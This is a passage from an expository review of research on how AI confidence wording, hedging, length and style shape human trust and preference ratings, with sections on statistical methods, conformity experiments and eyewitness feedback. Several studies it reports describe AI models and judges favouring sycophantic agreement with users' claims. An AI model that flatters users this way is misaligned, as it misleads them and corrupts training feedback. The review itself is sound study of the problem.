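*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) controlled wording more tightly. Each of its 301 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right, so the ratings measure perceived accuracy rather than preference. The exam questions were hard enough that most participants had to rely on what the model wrote.

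In the main experiment, 179 people read explanations worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the model's answer. Each came in three lengths. The long versions were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. Different participants saw the same question with different wording, so the researchers could compare reactions to the same answer.

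For all three models, each step up in stated confidence made people surer that the answer was right. People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, which is no real difference.

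Some of the longer explanations had the same flaw as Hosking and colleagues' cautious answers, because a model told to sound unsure also came up with reasons for doubt. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The answer is their velocity, but in the long "not sure" version the model suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions. The bare statements avoid this problem because "I am sure that the answer is A" and "I am not sure that the answer is A" give the same answer and no reasons. However, the reported tests of wording combine all three lengths, so they don't isolate the effect of wording in the bare statements.

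The other 122 participants, who read explanations in the models' normal style, did only slightly better than guessing, with AUC scores of 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored much higher, at 0.75 to 0.78. So those probabilities contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the main experiment using only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, with "not sure" on its least likely answers and "sure" on its most likely ones. People's estimates were better calibrated in these cases, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong. For the exam questions, participants also gave their own answers, which were no more accurate in the matched cases. Participants went along with the model 82% of the time.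 When they departed from it, they were right on 33% of questions, compared with 39% for the model on the same ones. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you what the right answer is, but a rater comparing two answers can treat doubt about one as a reason to choose the other.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people accepted more of a model's answers as correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. It measured harm as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was lowest when the explanation gave points for and against the answer.

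### Hedges on right and wrong answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with it. In its review of earlier work, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that such hedges reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. It also describes a study in which uncertain wording made people more likely to check the information themselves.

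A hedge that sends readers to a good source is useful whether the answer is right or wrong. A hedge that only makes them more suspicious helps them catch wrong answers but also leads them to doubt right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured both effects using recordings of a puzzle game, in which a person who could see the finished pattern but not the AI's pieces told the AI which piece to place. Instructions like "the pink piece" could fit several pieces, and the AI often chose the wrong one. In the study, 210 people took the instructor's place, read an exchange up to the AI's reply, and said whether they would accept the move or step in. The researchers kept the AI's choice of piece the same and changed only what participants could see.

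| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description, with hedges where the AI reported more uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

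With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Adding hedges to wrong moves, on top of the description, cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and of right moves by only 5. But only someone who already knows which moves are wrong could add hedges this way. When the hedges instead followed the AI's reported uncertainty, acceptance of right moves fell by about 18 points and of wrong moves by 7. In the turns used for this study, that reported uncertainty separated right moves from wrong ones no better than chance. The hedges therefore gave people no useful evidence, and their reaction to the hedges was susceptibility as defined earlier.

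Hedging a right move cut its acceptance from 87% to 49%, a drop of 38 points. Hedging about half of the wrong moves lowered their average acceptance by 21 points. If that whole drop came from the hedged moves, each hedge lowered acceptance by about 41 points. This comparison is rough, and the figures come from different groups of participants, but they suggest that a hedge lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount. People seem to react to the hedge itself, without being able to tell whether it is warranted.

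Participants in this study only said what they would do, and 64% of the AI's moves were wrong, a much higher error rate than most users meet. The result for precise descriptions also seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' finding, because here the added detail helped people reject wrong answers. This is probably because participants knew which piece they wanted. If they had asked for a pink spiral and the AI described a blue one, they could see the mistake. Most people reading about colliding carts had nothing to compare the explanation with. More detail makes an answer easier to judge only if the rater can check the details.

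People can also recognise that an AI sounds confident without following its advice. Participants who saw the board rated the AI's apparent confidence at 83 out of 100, about the same as those who saw only its message, but they accepted far fewer wrong moves.

Numerical confidence levels can mislead people in the same way as assertive wording. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), an AI displayed a confidence level with its advice. People relied on wrong advice at a rate of 41% when the AI was overconfident and 28% when it was well calibrated. Most people who used a badly calibrated AI thought its confidence was appropriate.

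Confidence doesn't always make people trust an AI more. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* mentions a study in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to more trust and better performance than overconfidence did. The title of *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a case in which people trusted confident judgements too little. The content of an answer can evidently matter as much as its tone, and people may be more likely to reject a confident accusation than a confidently stated date.

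### Sounding sure and being sure

People discount hedged answers whether or not they are right, so it matters whether models hedge mostly when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged without being asked in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. By the odds formula in the previous section, a reader who starts out 50% sure of an answer should drop to about 31% on seeing a hedge, but rise only to about 54% on seeing none. A hedge is therefore a fair warning, but its absence is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because about three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

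If a hedge lowers acceptance by 40 points wherever it appears, as in the puzzle study, then at these rates hedging would reduce acceptance of wrong answers by about 10 points on average and of right answers by about 4. This would help users modestly. The disadvantage for the model is more obvious, because each hedged answer is less likely to be accepted, including the 36% that were right.

These are averages, and models vary. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review of how people and machines express doubt. The relationship between how firmly the models worded their answers and whether those answers were correct ranged from a perfect match to a reversed one, with firmer wording on answers that were more often wrong. Conversation and subject matter also changed how the models expressed uncertainty. In studies the review cites,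 people used or understood the word "possible" to mean anything from a 17% chance to an 89% chance, so two raters could read very different amounts of doubt into the same hedge.

In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues compared how sure a model's explanations sounded with how sure the model was. GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true, explained each verdict and gave a score for its uncertainty, which the researchers then adjusted to fit its accuracy more closely. GPT-4o wrote a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation. The researchers asked 467 people in the United States to rate the assertiveness of four explanations each, from 0 to 10.

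The correlation between these ratings and the model's certainty was only 0.15. It was low partly because the researchers had changed the tone of two versions out of three without regard to how sure the model was. But even for the original explanations, the correlation was just 0.19 and not statistically significant. In a separate analysis, the researchers trained a language model on human ratings and used it to score the assertiveness of GPT-4's explanations. Those scores had a stronger correlation with certainty, 0.3, but tone was still a poor guide to how sure the model was.

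The study has two further limits. Its measure of "internal" certainty came from the model's own reports, not a direct reading of its computations. Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how assertive the explanations seemed, without testing whether people believed them. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants did become surer of an answer when the model expressed more confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) warns that people rely too much on wrong answers when models fail to express their uncertainty.

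### The same behaviour from a person and an AI

An AI can seem confident even when people read no written answer from it. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments without written answers at the University of Waterloo and University College London. In most of them, participants watched a supposed person or AI decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then guessed how confident the chooser had been, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated choices and response times the same way for the "person" and the "AI", so the two were equally accurate and equally fast.

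| Task | Description of the AI | Confidence attributed to the AI | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the pattern, with human-like behaviour | Robot | 54 | 46 |
| Finding the pattern, with machine-like behaviour | Robot | 64 | 52 |
| Finding the pattern, with machine-like behaviour | Computer algorithm | 57 | 48 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | Computer algorithm | 63 | 59 |

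In another experiment, participants made choices and then received advice. When the advice contradicted their choices, they changed their minds more often if it came from an algorithm than from a person.

The gap disappeared when the task was to name the emotion on a face, with participants seeing people and algorithms as about equally confident overall. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that the gap depends on how good people expect an AI to be at the task. To test this, they showed participants one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. The two then performed equally well, but participants still rated the formerly better one as more confident, by 59 to 55, so a reputation for accuracy can make the same behaviour seem more confident.

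In the first experiment, the gap between the robot and the person was largest at the start and shrank as participants watched more choices, but it did not disappear. Colombatto and Fleming planned the experiments between December 2022 and September 2024, and people's expectations of AI may have changed since then. The task is also very different from judging paragraphs of text.

In an ordinary preference comparison, both answers come from an AI, so this effect shouldn't favour either one. It could matter when raters compare an AI's answer with a person's, or when they know which model wrote which answer. The same words might then sound more confident coming from a model with a good reputation.

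## How to tell the effect of tone from length, formatting, flattery and real quality

Assertive answers are often also longer, tidier and more accurate than hesitant ones, so they would win many comparisons even if raters ignored tone. Suppose raters do ignore tone and pick the longer of two answers 65% of the time. If the more assertive answer is also the longer one in 800 of 1,000 pairs, it will win 520 of those pairs and 70 of the other 200, where it is shorter, for a total of 59%. A researcher who looked only at tone and which answer won would wrongly conclude that raters prefer assertiveness.

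Comparing only answers of equal length would solve the problem in this example, but real answers differ in dozens of ways at once, so few pairs match on all of them.

### Regression on many features

Regression estimates how much each feature adds to an answer's chance of winning when the other measured features stay the same. In an early example, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public set of preference labels from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and concision. A feature scored +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were about equal. The researchers then fitted this model to the raters' choices:

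chance that A wins = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is a feature's score and each α is its weight. The function σ turns the total into a probability, and a total of 0 gives 50%. If A is more assertive than B but otherwise equal, an assertiveness weight of 0.2 gives A a 55% chance of winning.

The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the labels in data it was not trained on, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs were both more likely to win. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis without parts of the data. They also removed individual features to imitate the effect of an unmeasured one. Agreement with the user was always among the strongest predictors, but in some versions an "authoritative" style was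 a stronger one.

This suggests that raters in real training data prefer assertive answers, beyond what truthfulness and the other features explain. But it depends on how well GPT-4 measured those features. If GPT-4 missed many factual errors, the analysis would attribute some of truthfulness's effect to tone. The opposite would happen if it took firm wording as a sign of truth, as people often do. The researchers checked labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2, although two language models could easily share such a bias. Their definition of "authoritative" also included answers that may lack nuance, which isn't the same as sounding sure.

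Flattery is hard to separate from quality for a similar reason. The user is sometimes right, and then a good answer will agree. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons won by the more agreeable answer minus the percentage won by the less agreeable one.

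| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid claims about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested claims about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreeing was reasonable, but Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured agreement with some invalid claims. The three datasets used different raters and instructions, so a weight estimated from one may not hold for another. It would be useful to check tone in the same way, because a preference for assertive answers is more worrying if it persists when those answers are wrong.

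### What chatbot leaderboards control for

Public leaderboards use regression to rank chatbots. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users see two answers to a prompt and vote for one. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast before users learn the models' names count towards the ranking. The standard calculation, called a Bradley–Terry model, gives each chatbot a strength, β, and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

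chance that A wins = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z is a difference in style between the answers, and each γ is its weight in the regression. The first version covered length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, the researchers divided the difference by the combined length of both answers. A difference of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore scores 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20.

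Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. But Li and colleagues warn that length and quality can have a common cause. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, so the regression could attribute some of that quality to style.

A later Arena analysis also covered emoji and emotional tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to mock them. The user's request can therefore affect both the tone of an answer and the vote.

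Arena has kept changing its controls. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it stopped controlling for style on the search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, it began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to, so Arena added a term for each bias. None of these controls measures assertiveness. Researchers could add it using Arena's published code for style-controlled rankings, but they would first need a good way to score it.

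If assertiveness received a positive weight, an unmeasured factor could still explain the result. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard on which answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their opponents won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Its users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people associate a wait with deeper thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern. For example, slower models might write better answers.

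### Matched pairs

Researchers can reduce that doubt by changing one feature of an answer and asking raters to choose between the two versions. If nothing else changed, any overall preference comes from that feature.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues separately tested the effects of length, list-style structure, jargon, sycophancy (here, excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and used the majority verdict. Four reward models and three LLM judges also compared the pairs.

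The researchers defined *skew* as the share of pairs in which the exaggerated version won, and *miscalibration* as how often a model disagreed with the human majority. Miscalibration here has nothing to do with stated confidence.

| Feature | Human skew | Reward models' skew |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Structure | about the same as the models' | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
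| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly below the human figure |

The reward models also scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time. On average across the five features, their choice differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, and for vagueness and jargon it differed on more than half. LLM judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, far more often than people did.

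The jargon result shows how much the choice of method can matter. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. In the matched pairs, raters chose the jargon version only 20.9% of the time. Perhaps answers with jargon are often more expert, and raters like the expertise rather than the jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers. The two comparisons also used different questions and raters, and raters of the matched pairs could declare a tie, so the other 79.1% may include ties.

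Matched pairs isolate a feature only if the rewrite changes nothing else. One of the paper's sample answers lists a healthier heart, stronger muscles and less stress as benefits of exercise. The longer version adds jogging, cycling, a daily target of 30 minutes and the hormone cortisol, so a rater who preferred it might have liked the extra facts rather than the length. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) found that prompting a model for one style also shifts others. The structure test may also have an error, because the published GPT-4o prompt for removing structure contains instructions to remove agreeable language instead.

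The human figures have limits too. With 100 pairs per feature, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The researchers themselves judged the vagueness pairs, which needed specialist knowledge. For the other features, participants had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them more careful than ordinary raters. They were also reading answers to someone else's question, so the sycophantic versions didn't flatter them personally.

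The five features do not include assertiveness. Vagueness is a different trait, since a vague claim such as "Exercise supports health" can sound certain. Researchers can still use the same method for tone, and they can use matched pairs both to test a reward model and to retrain it.

### Missing errors or declining to object

Matched pairs can show that tone changes raters' choices, but not how. An assertive tone might make errors harder to spot, or it might make raters less willing to call something an error. Signal detection, a method from psychology, separates these two effects. To use it, researchers need to know which answers are wrong and have raters judge accuracy. When a rater flags an answer as wrong, it counts as a *hit* if the answer is wrong and a *false alarm* if the answer is right.

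The method assumes that every answer gives the rater some impression of being wrong. The impression is stronger on average for wrong answers, but it varies, so the two groups overlap. The rater objects when the impression passes a threshold. If both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, then:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

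Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher percentages become positive and lower ones negative. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. A rater who is only guessing has a sensitivity of 0. A rater with a higher threshold needs a stronger impression before objecting.

Suppose raters judge the same claims in neutral and assertive wording, with these invented results.

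| Wording | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Assertive | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |

For neutral wording, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(20%) is −0.842, so sensitivity is 1.095. For assertive wording, z(40%) is −0.253 and z(10%) is −1.282, so sensitivity is about 1.03. Raters caught a third fewer errors in the assertive text, but they also wrongly objected to half as many right answers. Assertive wording mainly raised their threshold for objecting and barely changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If these results came from 100 right and 100 wrong answers in each wording, the difference in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, but the difference in thresholds probably would not be.

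The share of correct judgements can be misleading. If half the answers are wrong, raters judge 70% of the neutral answers correctly and 65% of the assertive ones. If only a fifth are wrong, the figures are 76% and 80%, so assertive wording seems to improve their judgement. The raters behave the same way in both cases, and only the mix of right and wrong answers differs. A total count of the errors that raters report, as in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, is also inadequate because it combines hits and false alarms.

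To apply the method to the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues in the previous section, we count rejected wrong moves as hits and rejected right moves as false alarms. With precise descriptions of the pieces, people had a sensitivity of 0.61 and a threshold of 0.49. When the AI also hedged according to its own reported uncertainty, the threshold fell to 0.13, as we would expect if hedges make people more willing to object. Sensitivity also fell, to 0.25, because the hedges did not track which moves were wrong.

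A higher threshold may mean that raters notice just as many problems but hesitate to contradict a confident text. It may also mean that the confident tone makes every claim, right or wrong, seem a little more believable. Both would produce the same hits and false alarms. To distinguish them, researchers would need to do something more, such as ask raters how confident they are or pay them for each error they find.

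### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared bias

The basic measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. But raters who share a bias aren't agreeing by chance, so correcting for chance doesn't remove the bias.

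In a hypothetical set of answer pairs, each pair has one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer is the more assertive one in half of the pairs. Answers appear on the left or right at random, so chance agreement is 50%. If two raters ignore tone and each has a 60% chance of choosing correctly, they agree on 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²), and kappa is only 0.04.

Now suppose both raters favor assertive wording. Each chooses correctly 90% of the time when the right answer is assertive, but only 30% of the time when it is hesitant. Their overall accuracy is still 60%. But they now agree on 82% of the pairs where the assertive answer is right and 58% of the pairs where the hesitant one is, or 70% overall, and kappa rises to 0.40. A manager who looked only at agreement would think the labels had become much better. If both raters always chose the assertive answer, kappa would reach 1 while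 their accuracy fell to 50%.

The same problem arises when a model is judged by its agreement with people. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, reward models disagreed with the human majority least about structure, on only 12.6% of pairs, and chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. Lists may have made those answers easier to read, but disagreement would also be low if people and reward models both overvalued lists. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of LLM judges did not correlate with more concrete measures, so a model they prefer is not necessarily better in other respects.

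In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowd-workers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply explained the mistake, and the other argued persuasively that the user was right. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Flattery is unlikely to explain the wrong choices, because the raters were not the users who had stated the belief. Some raters may have held the belief themselves, and others may have found the false argument convincing. The researchers could identify these mistakes only because they knew which reply was true.

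### What a good test of tone needs

A good test would keep an answer's content fixed and change only how sure it sounds. The Nobel question would need four answers, with a firm and a hedged version each for Lagerlöf and Deledda. Deleting a hedge also shortens an answer, so the firm version needs a phrase of similar length. For example, "I am not sure, but I think it was" could become "I am quite sure, and I know it was". People who don't know the purpose of the test should check that both versions of each answer make the same claim and don't differ in any other way that matters. Longer answers need more checking because rewriting can add reasons for doubt, as it did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

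The researchers must also know which answers are right. They can use questions with settled answers or plant the errors themselves. *Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, used a set of deliberately flawed answers. Assertive wording should appear equally often in right and wrong answers. Each rater should see only one version of a given answer, because seeing more would reveal what the study is testing.

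Raters should not know which model wrote each answer or what the researchers hope to find. Randomly placing answers on the left or right would balance out the position bias that Arena found. Collecting preference labels from one group and accuracy judgements from another would also help, because asking raters to look for errors may change what they prefer. Researchers could then count hits and false alarms from the accuracy judgements and use the preference labels to test whether tone affects the data that companies train on.

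Testing the effect of tone takes more data than many experiments collect. Researchers need nearly 400 independent judgements for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often raters prefer an answer. Detecting a rise to 55% takes about four times as many. Judgements from the same rater or about the same question are not fully independent, so a reliable test needs many raters and many questions.

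## How social pressure and feedback change a person's stated confidence

The tests in the previous section changed the answer shown to the rater. Other people can also affect a rater's judgement, by giving their own answers or by commenting on the rater's. A rater who picks Deledda and then learns that most colleagues did too may feel surer, both because the colleagues may have looked the prize up and because it is more comfortable to be in the majority.

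Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished two reasons people go along with others. Under *informational influence*, people accept what someone else says as evidence about reality. Under *normative influence*, they do what others expect of them, for example to avoid ridicule. The two usually occur together, but people sometimes say things they don't believe to fit in, or believe an opponent they have no wish to please. Informational influence can be sound if the other people know something, but a wish to fit in has no bearing on whether an answer is correct.

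### Asch's line experiments

In the best-known test of group pressure, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was easy to see. Each student sat with six to eight people who posed as participants but worked for Asch. On 12 of the 18 rounds, they all named the same wrong line. The student had to answer aloud, just after what Asch called "a group of equals" had given the wrong answer.

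The 123 students were wrong on 36.8% of those rounds, according to Franzen and Mader (2023) in *The power of social influence*. The 44 closest repetitions of the experiment averaged 25%. In *Culture and Conformity*, Bond and Smith (1996) combined 133 studies from 17 countries that used the line task. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and tended to be higher in countries where people put more weight on the group than on the individual. They also calculated that Asch's figure had a margin of error of about 10 points, so a repetition that gets 30% or 45% doesn't contradict it.

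Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2021 with 210 people recruited at the University of Bern, and analysed results from 202. Five of the six people in the room worked for the researchers and gave a wrong answer on 6 of 10 rounds. Participants were wrong on 33% of those rounds on average, but the figure ranged from 10% to 47% depending on the lines shown. When the group answered correctly, almost nobody made a mistake.

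The researchers also paid half of the participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and these participants were still wrong on 25% of the rounds. Franzen and Mader review earlier studies of payment, which had mixed results. In an experiment by Baron and colleagues with 90 participants, a chance of a $20 prize roughly halved conformity on an easy eyewitness task but increased it on a hard one. Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 people online the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions and found that people chose that answer more often when a correct answer earned them money.

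These results make more sense if we separate the wish to fit in from the belief that others might know the answer. Paying people for accuracy means they lose money if they give a wrong answer just to fit in, but it also gives them more reason to copy others when they are unsure. Payment should therefore mostly help people resist the group on easy tasks, where they can see the answer for themselves, but it may make them listen to the group more on hard ones. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differed in other ways and some were small.

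### What changes when people answer in private

If people conform only to avoid looking odd, they should stop when nobody can see their answers. Deutsch and Gerard tested this with 101 students in New York. Some did the line task face to face with three people working for the researchers. Others sat behind partitions and pressed a button, while lights on a panel showed what they believed were three other students' answers. Each student did 36 rounds in two series of 18, and the other three answers were wrong in 24 of them.

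In some versions, students wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's. They either threw the sheet away afterwards or signed it and handed it in. The table shows the average number of times students made the same mistake as the others.

| Situation | Nothing written first | Written, then thrown away | Written, signed and handed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | 1.67 | 2.52 |
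| Behind partitions | 5.92 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Behind partitions, with a group prize | 12.47 | not tested | not tested |

Without a written answer, partitions reduced the errors only from 7.08 to 5.92. Many students hadn't realised that the others could not tell whose answer was whose, so some may still have been trying to fit in. The 5.92 errors are therefore better read as an upper limit on informational influence in this task than as a measure of it.

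The group prize had a much larger effect. Deutsch and Gerard told some students behind partitions that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. These students had a reason to be accurate, yet they copied more than twice as many mistakes as students who were offered no prize. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, and nobody in the comparison group did. The students competing for the prize may also have trusted each other's answers more, assuming that everyone would look more carefully, although Deutsch and Gerard saw no reason to expect a difference in trust.

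Writing an answer down before hearing the others removed most of the errors, even when the student was going to throw the sheet away. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students thought someone might see the sheet, so they gave another group an erasable pad that clearly no one else would read. This also reduced errors, but by less than a signed sheet did. Part of the benefit seems to come from having already settled on an answer, and part from not wanting to be seen changing it.

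Private answers can also show whether a group's influence lasts after the group has gone. *Computer Mediated Social Comparative Feedback Does Not Affect Metacognitive Regulation of Memory Reports* (Rechdan, Sauer and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about a story while looking at false tallies of how six others had answered. On a later memory test, they were more likely to give the answers the supposed majority had chosen, particularly about details that were hard to remember, even when the researchers told them to ignore the tallies. If they had only been trying to fit in, they would have had little reason to keep giving those answers.

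### Feedback after the answer

The line experiments recorded only people's answers, and someone who names the wrong line to avoid a fuss may not be any surer that it's right. Research on eyewitnesses measures confidence directly. In a police lineup, a witness looks at a suspect and several *fillers*, people the police know are innocent, and picks someone or says that the culprit isn't there. An officer might then say, "Good, you identified the suspect." Although the witness has already chosen, the remark can change how sure they later claim to have been.

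Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed in 1998 that feedback can change how confident eyewitnesses say they were. Wells, Olson and Charman repeated the experiment with delays in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (2003). They showed 253 students a one-minute video of a man planting a bomb on a roof, and then six photographs that did not include him. The experimenter encouraged hesitant students to pick someone, so every student picked an innocent man. The experimenter randomly told some students that they had identified the actual suspect, told others that the suspect was someone else, and gave the rest no feedback. The students then reported how certain they had been when they chose, from 0% to 100%.

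| Feedback | Feedback and questions at once | Feedback at once, questions two days later | Both two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You identified the actual suspect" | 64% | 76% | 71% |
| None | 37% | 44% | 44% (same group) |
| "The actual suspect was" someone else | 49% | 45% | 37% |

Confirming feedback raised students' recalled confidence by 1.19 standard deviations (the effect size *d*). If confidence follows a normal curve, the average student who received this feedback recalled being surer than about 88% of those who received none. Telling students they were wrong had no clear effect on their recalled confidence. *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses*, a later meta-analysis by Douglass and Steblay (2006), also found smaller effects for feedback that people were wrong.

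The researchers asked how confident the witnesses had been *at the time of the choice*, which nothing that happened later could change. Hearing that the choice was right could reasonably make a witness surer from then on, because an officer may know things that the witness doesn't. The students who received confirming feedback also recalled having a better view of the man and paying closer attention to his face, though all the students had watched the same video.

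*The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014) combined 20 published studies with about 7,000 participants. The National Academies slides *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables* list effect sizes of 0.98 for how confident witnesses remembered being, 0.58 for how good a view they remembered having, and 0.48 for how closely they remembered paying attention. *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements* (Smalarz, 2015) reports that 6% of mistaken witnesses in these studies claimed to have been at least 80% confident when they had received no feedback, compared with 29% after confirming feedback.

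### Confidence that stops tracking accuracy

Feedback seems to affect confidence more in people who are wrong, probably because they have less of a memory to rely on. If so, a listener can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from everyone's confidence. Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026), in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, tested 1,565 people online. Each watched a video of four football fans attacking another man and then saw four lineups, two of which included one of the attackers. After each choice, a message said either "You did very well! This matches what most people answered" or "This is unexpected. Most people gave a different answer." The researchers assigned the messages at random, so neither contained any information about the choice. Participants then rated their confidence in the choice.

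The published counts allow a comparison of right and wrong answers, where "high confidence" means a rating above 70%.

| Message | Answers that were right | Right answers with high confidence | Wrong answers with high confidence | High-confidence answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Most people gave a different answer" | 43% | 27% | 13% | 62% |
| "This matches what most people answered" | 43% | 53% | 39% | 50% |

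Accuracy was the same in both rows because people had answered before they received the message. But the favourable message nearly doubled the share of right answers rated with high confidence and tripled the share of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of a high rating (see the earlier section on confidence) fell from about 2.2 to 1.4, so a high rating after the favourable message was weaker evidence that the person was right.

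Bell and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate which participants had recognised a face or noticed that no attacker was present, and which had guessed. Among people who had recognised what they saw, high confidence was 72% as common after the unfavourable message as after the favourable one. Among those who guessed, the figure was 24% for people who picked someone and 33% for people who rejected the lineup. The experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't show how much of the gap came from praise and how much from discouragement.

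Confirming feedback to witnesses can make it harder for listeners to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Smalarz describes an experiment, published with Wells in 2014, in which people watched videos of witnesses giving testimony. When the witnesses had received no feedback, viewers believed 70% of the accurate ones and 36% of the mistaken ones. When the witnesses had received confirming feedback, viewers believed about 63% of each group.

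### Why the order of the questions matters

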